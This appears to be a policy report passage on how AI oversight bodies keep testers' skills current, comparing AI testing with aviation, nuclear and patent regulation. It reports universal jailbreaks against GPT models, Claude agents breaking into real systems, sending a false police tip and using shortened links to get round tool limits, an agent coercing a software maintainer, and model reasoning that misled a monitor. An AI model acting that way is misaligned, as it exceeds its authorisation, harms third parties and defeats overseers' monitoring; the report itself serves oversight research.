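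Testers also try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with crimes. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests. AISI's specialists found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, equivalent to about 80 years on a single processor, to search for such attacks automatically. The people at AISI were evidently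 still useful despite this very large automated search.

Knowing a particular attack may be of little use once the developer has blocked it. The ability to invent new attacks stays useful for longer, though it probably depends on frequent practice. Inventing attacks is also a different skill from training a frontier model, and a researcher who excels at one could be poor at the other. Confirming that a jailbreak works takes far less skill than finding one.

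### Records, reruns and new tests

Auditing skill was enough to find an important gap in one of Anthropic's 2026 investigations. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The company had used an AI agent to decide which transcripts to search, and the agent missed some. According to Anthropic's September 9 assessment, staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

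An ordinary auditor checks that a set of records is complete before reading them. Someone could have found the same gap by comparing Anthropic's list of transcripts with a list of all the tests it had run, without knowing how Claude works.

Repeating a developer's test may require more current knowledge than it seems to. If a developer reports a score on TerminalBench, a public set of programming tasks, an overseer who copies the procedure exactly will probably get the same score and conclude that the developer was honest. But AISI found that TerminalBench scores kept improving even when it allowed ten times as many tokens as public evaluations typically report. An exact repetition would therefore confirm an honestly reported score that understates what the model can do.

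Designing new tests requires people who understand the danger as well as people who understand the models. One of AISI's simulated networks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. Building it required knowledge of how real attacks work, and a security specialist's knowledge of attacks doesn't need to be as current as a model tester's knowledge of models. But no model completed the exercise with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a specialist working alone with the usual token limit might have concluded that no model could do it.

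Some test faults are simpler. In a hacking exercise in July 2026, some of AISI's instructions wrongly suggested that the agent could complete the task only by going beyond what it was supposed to do. The institute now does more checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and a careful person with a checklist could do much of that work.

### Investigating incidents

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported less serious incidents involving real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms that it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

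The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) dates the best-known case to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

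An investigator could establish these facts with little knowledge of AI. Submitting a form sends a request to a website, so a complete log of requests to outside sites would have included the tip and the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents reportedly filled in on the State Department's website.

The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. Requiring companies to report an incident within three days of finding it would have saved six days, while requiring them to search their logs every week might have saved about 65, provided that the search recognised the tip as a problem.

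Such searches are large but partly mechanical. For its September assessment, Anthropic checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. An overseer could inspect a random sample of the rejected transcripts to estimate how often the search had missed something.

Working out why the model acted as it did is harder. The instructions in the Philadelphia case told Claude not to enter personal data, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not mention other forms. The model may have treated the omission as permission or paid little attention to the restrictions. A tester could investigate by running the task many times with instructions that ban all forms, but would need access to the same model and enough experience to build a realistic copy of the situation.

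The link-shortening cases also take some knowledge to interpret. Anthropic had limited the fetching tool to prevent actions such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request. An investigator who did not know this might think a shortened link in the log was harmless. A security engineer would recognise it as a way round the limit, even if they had never trained a language model.

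Claude's earlier break-ins show how easily an investigator can misread a model's reasons. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, which is how its written reasoning had repeatedly described them. By September, Anthropic's researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

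The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. They also found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

An auditor could have challenged the July explanation without any experiments, by pointing out that the only evidence of what the model believed was its own account. Relying on that account was similar to the mistake Madoff's examiners made when they relied on his records. But the auditor could not have supplied a better explanation, which required the developer's cooperation and people who knew how to rerun and alter the transcript.

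### Thresholds and unforeseen risks

A threshold for extra safeguards has to specify how much of an ability is dangerous and how testers should measure it. A cybersecurity specialist can judge how much damage a 14-hour hacking task might do, and that judgement should remain useful for some time, but the method of measuring the ability goes out of date sooner. If the threshold were a 30% success rate, the model in AISI's example would fall far short of it with 2 million tokens and reach it with 50 million.

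A statistician can spot another weakness, even without ever having used the models. In May 2026, AISI's estimates for long hacking tasks relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the institute had timed few human experts on them. With six tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 17 percentage points, so a statistician would hesitate to base a release decision on so small a set.

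Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that setting thresholds for computing power requires people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". An official might acquire that understanding through regular contact with researchers, as Collins did with the physicists.

Von Knebel thought that closeness to frontier development might be essential for one task, foreseeing new risks. UK AISI is closer than most outsiders, but it did not foresee what happened during its own hacking exercise in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations.

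In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI first noticed the problem when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The alert came from the kind of general monitoring many organisations use, which was not designed for AI tests. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and then read the transcripts with help from automated scanning.

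AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it later wrote, "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Some of its staff almost certainly knew what the new models could do, but the institute was still following a decision made for older ones. Hiring more researchers with current skills might not have helped. If the decision had been set to expire when the next generation of models arrived, someone would at least have had to reconsider it.

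Anthropic did not foresee the danger either. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no permitted solution. The company's researchers do current frontier work, so frontier-current expertise doesn't guarantee foresight. These cases don't show that such expertise is useless, because nobody records the dangers that researchers noticed and prevented.

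Testers also use their recent experience to advise ministers. In September 2026 AISI's Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute told the prime minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such advice depends on knowing how a wide range of safety methods perform on the latest models, so a tester who knew only one method well could not give it alone.

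### Outside evaluators and licensed auditors

Governments could also get current skills from outside testers, as developers already do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists cybersecurity tests by Irregular and by the two government bodies, and tests by Apollo Research for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. An overseer that used such groups would not need its own specialist in every danger, but it would have to understand their reports well enough to notice when two of them conflicted.

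METR's investigation of the four break-ins is the most ambitious example so far. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with its investigators. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR needs Anthropic's consent for this access, whereas bank examiners have legal powers to demand similar evidence. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own July incident. Evidently few people can do this work, since one small organisation may end up investigating both a leading developer and the government body that tests that developer's models.

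A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to use a licensed private auditor. CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit models. The bill would move CAISI out of the standards agency NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million for it, ten times its current yearly allocation. In July 2026 the bill's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not formally introduced it. According to Transformer, the whole bill had little chance of passing in that Congress, though the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

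Licensing would give CAISSI a job closer to a bank examiner's. Private auditors would do most of the elicitation, and the centre would judge whether they did it well. Some of the centre's work would be simple. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside company. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. An inspector could have checked the connection from the test machine in a few minutes, and a licence could require that check before every test.

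Judging an auditor's elicitation is much harder, because a report that a model lacks a dangerous ability looks the same whether the auditor was thorough or unskilled. CAISSI could give several auditors the same model and see which drew out the most ability, but if they all used last year's tools, they would agree on an estimate that was too low. The centre would therefore need at least a few testers who could sometimes draw out more than the auditors did, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

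The draft also does not require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations, a weakness that better testers could not fix. A company could release a model even after an auditor found a dangerous ability in it.

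## What model access, secondments and rotation have done for regulators' skills

Skills that last only months are of little use to an overseer unless its staff can keep renewing them. Aviation and nuclear regulators have faced the same problem, though their inspectors' skills go out of date more slowly, and they have rules on what an inspector must have done recently before doing a particular job. US government auditors have examined some of these arrangements, but they mostly checked whether inspectors got their training and what the inspectors thought of it, not whether it made them better at their jobs.

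### Which flight inspectors must keep flying

Some FAA inspectors give pilots tests and watch them at work. The FAA's *Flight Standards Inspector Resource Program (FSIRP) Policy Updates* (2015) lists 16 of these inspectors' jobs and the qualifications for each. The table shows four of these jobs. A proficiency check tests how a pilot handles emergencies and difficult manoeuvres, while a line check covers an ordinary flight.

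| Job | Licence for that model of aircraft | Training on that model, normally every year | Training on that category of aircraft in the past two years | Up-to-date flying tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check, as a member of the crew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proficiency check, from the observer's seat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat line check, from the observer's seat | No | No | Yes | Yes, on any aircraft of the same category and class |
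| Watching a flight instructor, from the observer's seat | No | No | No | No |

An inspector who served as crew also needed a medical certificate and had to meet the recent-experience rules for pilots. The FAA's other requirements were the same for an inspector who judged a proficiency check without touching the controls. It evidently thought that an inspector needs recent practice on that aircraft to judge how a pilot copes with an engine failure, but not to watch an instructor.

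The FAA was still using the list when it issued *Qualification and Currency Requirements for an Operations ASI to Perform Job Functions* (2023), which clarified the rules for two small helicopters. Inspectors who could not reach the controls still had to meet special training and experience requirements to test pilots for a licence, but they were exempt for several other evaluations and observations.

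An AI overseer could write a similar list. It might require anyone who signs off an elicitation to have fully tested a model released in the past six months, but exempt the auditors who check records. The FAA's list shows only what the agency believed its inspectors needed, since it includes no evidence that inspectors who fly regularly judge pilots better.

Requiring recent experience also does not ensure that anyone has it. One FAA office finds inspectors for local offices that have nobody suitable. It used to ask qualified inspectors directly and usually got no reply, so in 2015 the agency made the work compulsory. If nobody was both qualified and current, the office could authorise the "best qualified" person for a single test. It looked first for someone with the right licence who was out of practice, then for someone licensed on a similar aircraft, and finally for anyone available nearby.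 A small AI overseer would quickly be down to the last of these options. It should at least record when it has used a substitute, because a report by an out-of-practice tester can look the same as any other.

In 2024, the FAA created inspector posts for people who know the industry well but may not be medically fit or actively flying, according to its *Reissuance of Aviation Safety Inspector Flight Oversight Positions Notice* (2025). These inspectors can do many of the same jobs as others if they meet the requirements for each one, but they are not allowed to sit within reach of the controls. The FAA wanted a wider choice of recruits, so the change is only weak evidence that recent flying matters less than the agency once thought.

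### Inspectors who thought they knew too little

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed FAA inspectors about their technical training. The FAA was spending about $43 million a year to train roughly 3,700 inspectors, or about $11,600 each. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) reports that only about half of the inspectors thought they had enough technical knowledge for their jobs, and only 23% thought they got technical training in time to use it. The inspectors' union, PASS, emphasised in *GAO Report on FAA Inspector Training Cites Deficiencies, Solutions* that 43% of those surveyed rarely or never received technical training before scheduled oversight work.

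These figures may make the inspectors' answers seem more negative than they were. GAO generally counted only the two most favourable answers on its scale, and the Department of Transportation objected that "moderate extent" was also a positive answer. According to FAA records, the agency approved about 90% of requests for technical courses, though only 28% of inspectors thought they got the courses they asked for.

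FAA officials replied that the inspectors wanted skills that had become less important. The agency was moving from spot checks of aircraft towards checking whether an airline's own safety systems worked, which called for auditing, data analysis and risk assessment. Managers in the division that inspects airlines compared the skills their staff had with those the staff would need, and found critical gaps in every area except technical proficiency. The officials added that inspectors already had a lot of technical knowledge from earlier careers in aviation.

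This disagreement was much like the one about AI overseers. GAO could not settle it, since the FAA had not identified which technical skills each type of inspector needed and had done little to measure whether training improved inspectors' work. The later failures over the 737 MAX do not settle it either, because they mainly involved the agency's engineers, not its inspectors. But an AI overseer would find it harder to rely on what recruits already know, because knowledge of current models goes out of date much faster than knowledge of aircraft.

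Fifteen years later, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) found that the FAA still did not regularly assess skill gaps across its inspectors and engineers. The FAA agreed to start doing so and to review its training regularly, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open in December 2025. If an AI overseer took five years to find the gaps in its testers' skills, the skills they needed would have changed by then.

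The FAA also relied on the aviation industry to teach inspectors about new technology. Industry provided nearly half of the agency's technical training in 2004. From 2002 to 2004, the FAA got about 17% of its industry training in exchange for services, such as delegating authority to conduct inspections. One regional official counted 57 occasions in five years on which inspectors had accepted free training from manufacturers or operators. GAO recommended safeguards to make sure such training did not limit the FAA's power to enforce its rules. If a developer offered an AI overseer's staff free courses or free use of a model, the overseer would need similar safeguards.

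### Examiners who must keep examining

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactor operators, and its examiners test them. The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) requires examiners to take a refresher on reactor technology and another on a simulator every three years, and to give at least one complete operating test every calendar year. An examiner who misses a year must give a test while a chief examiner assesses them, and one inactive for more than 24 months must also take a refresher in examination techniques.

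These examiners stay current mainly by examining people, and the refresher rules do not require them to spend time running a real reactor. The NRC similarly requires its cybersecurity inspectors to do at least a week of cyber inspections every three years. This kind of practice is close to what an AI overseer needs for elicitation, since testers could stay good at it by testing every new model, without ever training one.

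AI testers would need to complete their training much faster than nuclear inspectors are required to. When an operations inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moves to a plant with an unfamiliar reactor design, the agency allows up to 24 months to complete training on it. AI developers announce a model version's retirement after a median of eleven months, so a tester on the NRC's timetable could finish learning about a model after its developer had withdrawn it.

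Other parts of the NRC's rules would transfer more easily. An inspector whose training has lapsed after a move to another job may join an inspection under a team leader's supervision, but may not work alone until the training is up to date. The NRC also bases some compulsory training on past failures. It added training on the assumptions behind a plant's design after reviewing problems at the Fort Calhoun and San Onofre plants. An AI overseer could build its next refresher around the mistakes that UK AISI described after its own agents targeted real people in July 2026.

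### How long an inspector stays at one plant

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. It limits how long each one can stay, originally to five years, mainly to keep them objective rather than to keep their skills current. In *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), GAO agreed that moving inspectors helped their objectivity. But the NRC expected inspectors to lose money when they moved, and GAO recommended that it encourage moves rather than require them.

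The NRC kept the limit but later lengthened it. According to NRC (1997), the five-year limit appeared to have helped objectivity, but staff were planning to try a seven-year one. By 2022 the limit was seven years, and the agency also discouraged residents from joining social activities with plant employees (NRC, 2022). In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years because it had trouble filling the posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

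The commission asked its staff to assess later how this and other changes had affected recruitment and retention. That assessment could show whether a longer stay makes the job easier to fill. The NRC would also have to find out whether inspectors in their ninth year overlook more than those in their second to learn about objectivity.

The NRC has added a cheaper safeguard for resident inspectors at some nuclear fuel plants. Its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) lets them stay at one site for up to ten years but requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another. The residents are generalists, and specialists from regional offices carry out detailed inspections of subjects such as radiation control. A new resident normally overlaps with the previous one for about three months. An AI overseer could adopt all of these practices.

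### Patent examiners' visits to industry

US patent examiners can visit companies and laboratories to see new technology in use. In fiscal year 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) provided 98 visits for 322 examiners, according to its *Call for collaboration with stakeholders*, and it has since added virtual visits. Hosts volunteer, and the USPTO pays for the examiners' travel so that they are not indebted to the hosts for it.

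A visit can still bring examiners close to the people whose applications they decide. The law firm Klarquist (2017) describes a trip on which 11 examiners visited ten companies, universities and other organisations around Portland, Oregon, including Intel and Nike. The firm also hosted a happy hour where the examiners met people from the local biotech and chemical industries.

The office's attendance figures do not show what the examiners learned. To measure this, the office could choose at random among the examiners who asked to go, then compare how often those who went and those who did not missed relevant earlier inventions. A visit of a few hours probably works best for learning what a technology is for and whom to ask about it. The hosts decide what to show, so an AI tester on a similar visit might see a developer's most impressive safety work and none of its failed experiments.

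### What each kind of model access teaches

AI testers can practise on the product itself from their own desks, but how much they learn depends on what the developer lets them do.

| Access | What staff can learn | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The version that customers use | How the model behaves, how tools and token budgets affect it, and which attacks get past its safeguards | What it could do with its safeguards off |
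| A version without misuse filters | How well it does tasks that the filters would normally block | Abilities that its training may have hidden |
| Permission to train it further and study its internals | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability, and whether it recognises tests | How the developer built it |
| Logs and internal documents | What the developer tested, what went wrong and who knew | Anything that nobody wrote down |
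| Time in the developer's research team | Why the researchers chose one method and which others failed | How rival developers work |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. A tester with an unfiltered model could spend months attacking it without learning that the company had already seen it misbehave in internal use. An auditor with every internal document might discover that immediately, but would not get better at elicitation by reading.

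Using a model also teaches little about how its developer trained it. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may have removed certain chemistry papers from the training data, trained the model to refuse, or placed a separate filter in front of it. Customers see the same refusal in each case. A tester who can switch off the filter can find out whether it caused the refusal. If the model still refuses, the tester can train it a little further. If it then gives a good answer, the model probably already contained the knowledge.

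If the extra training fails, the tester will not know how thoroughly the developer removed the papers or whether a slightly different method would have left the knowledge in place. The developer's researchers may know, because they can change one part of the training and see what happens. For example, they might train twenty small models on different data, then train the large one on the data that worked best. An outsider sees only the large model and has to guess what the researchers learned from the small ones.

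An overseer can find out what a finished model can do without this knowledge. The knowledge matters more for judging a developer's claim that a new training method has made a model safe, or for predicting what the next model will be like. For those tasks, a few people with recent experience inside a lab could be more useful than a larger number who have only used the models.

### Seventeen days without new models

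In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to new American models for reasons unrelated to its skills. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and gave it only to a group of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

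Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing GPT-5.6 before its launch a few months earlier. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25.

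On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because Anthropic had withheld it before Politico's story appeared. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can normally use the same version as any customer. But it may not have a version without filters, and anything it finds comes too late to fix before release.

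Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. They suggest that the institute also do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping other organisations to test AI. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. Shared software can also preserve some of a tester's skill. If one tester finds that models need a larger token budget, the institute can change the default, and colleagues who had not noticed the problem will get better results.

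### When testers cannot afford to practise

Testers also need computing power, both to examine a model and to stay in practice. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the proposal for quarterly government surveys of AI developers, argues that the cost is excluding outsiders. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with tokens and powerful chips can do the research needed to hold developers to account.

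His example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another safety research group, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. According to Frazier, the two groups worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, and OpenAI supplied $400,000 in credits for using its models.

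That sum would buy 40,000 test runs at the $10 average AISI reported for runs limited to 50 million tokens, but only about 333 runs of tasks that need a billion tokens, at about $1,200 each. Testers who rely on such gifts may also hesitate to publish a finding that could lose them the next one. A public overseer could avoid this by paying for its own computing.

But more credits would not have solved the whole problem. Frazier complained that investigators still did not know how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and the missing files might have shown this. The incident supports his claim that outsiders depend on developers, but the lack of documents seems to have mattered at least as much as the cost of computing.

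### How often skills need refreshing

A simple calculation illustrates how much regular refreshers could help. It assumes that knowledge of current models loses half its value every 12 months, that a full refresh restores it to 100%, and that staff learn nothing in between. Nobody has measured the half-life, so 12 months is only an illustration. If the half-life is h and the time between refreshes is T, the average level is (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (0.693 × T/h). With a refresh every 24 months, the average is 0.75 / 1.386, or 54%.

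The last column assumes that half of what staff need is durable, such as statistics and audit method, and never loses its value.

| Time between refreshes | Level just before the next one | Average level | Average level if half the knowledge is durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| 6 months | 71% | 85% | 92% |
| 12 months | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| 24 months | 25% | 54% | 77% |
| 36 months | 13% | 42% | 71% |

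Refreshing staff knowledge every six months instead of every 24 raises the average share that is current by 30 percentage points if all the knowledge is perishable, but by only 15 if half of it is durable. An overseer would therefore gain most by refreshing its elicitation specialists' knowledge often, and could refresh its record-checkers' knowledge much less often. On the NRC's three-year cycle, an AI tester's perishable knowledge would fall to about an eighth of its original level before each refresh.

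The result depends heavily on the assumed half-life. With a six-month half-life, refreshing every 24 months would give an average of 34%, and refreshing every six months would give 72%. With a two-year half-life, the averages would be 72% and 92%. Testers who work with new models every week keep learning between refreshes, so their true average would be higher.

Refreshers also take time. Suppose each one lasts a month, during which staff do no oversight. A tester refreshed after every six months of work is available for six months out of seven, and one refreshed after every 24 months is available for 24 out of 25. Multiplying the average knowledge level by the time available gives 72% for the first tester and 52% for the second if all the knowledge is perishable. If half is durable, the figures are 79% and 74%, so the more frequent refreshers add only five percentage points. This calculation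 treats two half-informed testers as equal to one fully informed tester, which overstates their value for elicitation, where both might miss the same dangerous ability.

An overseer could get more from the same number of refreshers by staggering them. Suppose each of its four testers gets a refresher every 24 months. If all four go together, they all fall to 25% just before the next one. If one goes every six months, the team still averages 54%, but its most current member averages 85% and never falls below 71%. That person could lead the elicitation while the others did work that depended less on the latest models. Staggering would also avoid losing everyone's knowledge of a developer at once, as the New York Fed nearly did with JPMorgan when it replaced its team there in 2011.

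By the same calculation, a tester would lose only about 3% of their perishable knowledge in 17 days without any new models. AISI lost more in September by missing the chance to test particular models before release.

### Secondments and fixed terms

A secondment, in which someone works temporarily for another organisation and then returns, could provide the kind of refresh the calculation assumes. AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the US Tech Force brings technologists into federal agencies for fixed terms. According to von Knebel, Canada aims to place 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in public service through its exchange programme, now renamed the Build Canada Exchange. Singapore also sends civil servants to work in private companies. The US, Canadian and Singaporean programmes serve government in general, so they do not test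 whether secondments improve AI oversight.

A researcher from a developer would arrive with current skills, which would then start to fade. According to the 24-month row of the table, someone who spent two years at an overseer without a refresh would finish with a quarter of their perishable knowledge. Over a one-year term they would retain an average of 72%, but they would have less time to learn how to supervise. A senior OCC examiner thought it took about 18 months just to get to know JPMorgan. One compromise would be to pair permanent supervisors who know each developer with technical colleagues who rotate through on shorter terms.

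Slow hiring can waste some of a recruit's knowledge. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the former AISI adviser Peter Wallich says long security checks can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified discussions. On the same assumed half-life, someone who left a lab and waited six months for clearance would start classified work with 71% of their perishable knowledge. Wallich also thinks name-blind applications and standardised interview panels can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. AISI has tried faster approval for specialist posts while keeping its interview standards.

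Sending an overseer's staff to a developer would teach them more about training models. But the developer would have to trust them with its secrets, which they would have to promise not to reveal. A tester might return knowing that a rival's safety method was likely to fail, but be unable to explain why without revealing those secrets. The overseer and the developer would need to agree in advance which dangers the staff could report.

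### Guarding against capture

The strongest objection to these exchanges is that people who come from developers, or hope to join them, may regulate those companies too leniently. The evidence is mixed. The study of regulators' careers found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was tough, which does not suggest that banks mainly rewarded leniency. Von Knebel's brief cites research in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. An overseer could take people off decisions about likely future employers near the end of their terms.

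Von Knebel recommends that regulators wait at least two years before working for a company they have overseen. This would stop companies from swaying regulators with the promise of an immediate job. The wait would be unusually harmful in AI, because a researcher who spent two years away from frontier models would keep only a quarter of their perishable knowledge, given the assumed one-year half-life. Few employers offer comparable work, so a tester who had examined all the leading developers might have no similar job to move to. Von Knebel acknowledges that waiting periods can deter good recruits. An overseer could reduce this effect by assigning each secondee to only one or two developers, so that the ban covered fewer companies.

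Other safeguards are less burdensome. Von Knebel suggests publishing the subject of every substantive meeting between regulators and companies, and having an independent body monitor industry's influence. The brief also advises governments to combine several ways of getting outside input, such as advisory councils and public consultations, so that none dominates. These measures would help outsiders notice favouritism, although the brief does not estimate how much of it they would prevent.

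Von Knebel also warns that borrowed experts can leave a regulator more dependent than before if it learns nothing from them. The overseer could require each secondee to train a permanent colleague and leave behind working test software and notes on which methods had failed. It could then ask the colleague to run the next test alone. If that test drew out much less of the model's ability than the secondee's had, the overseer would know that it would lose the skill when the secondee left.
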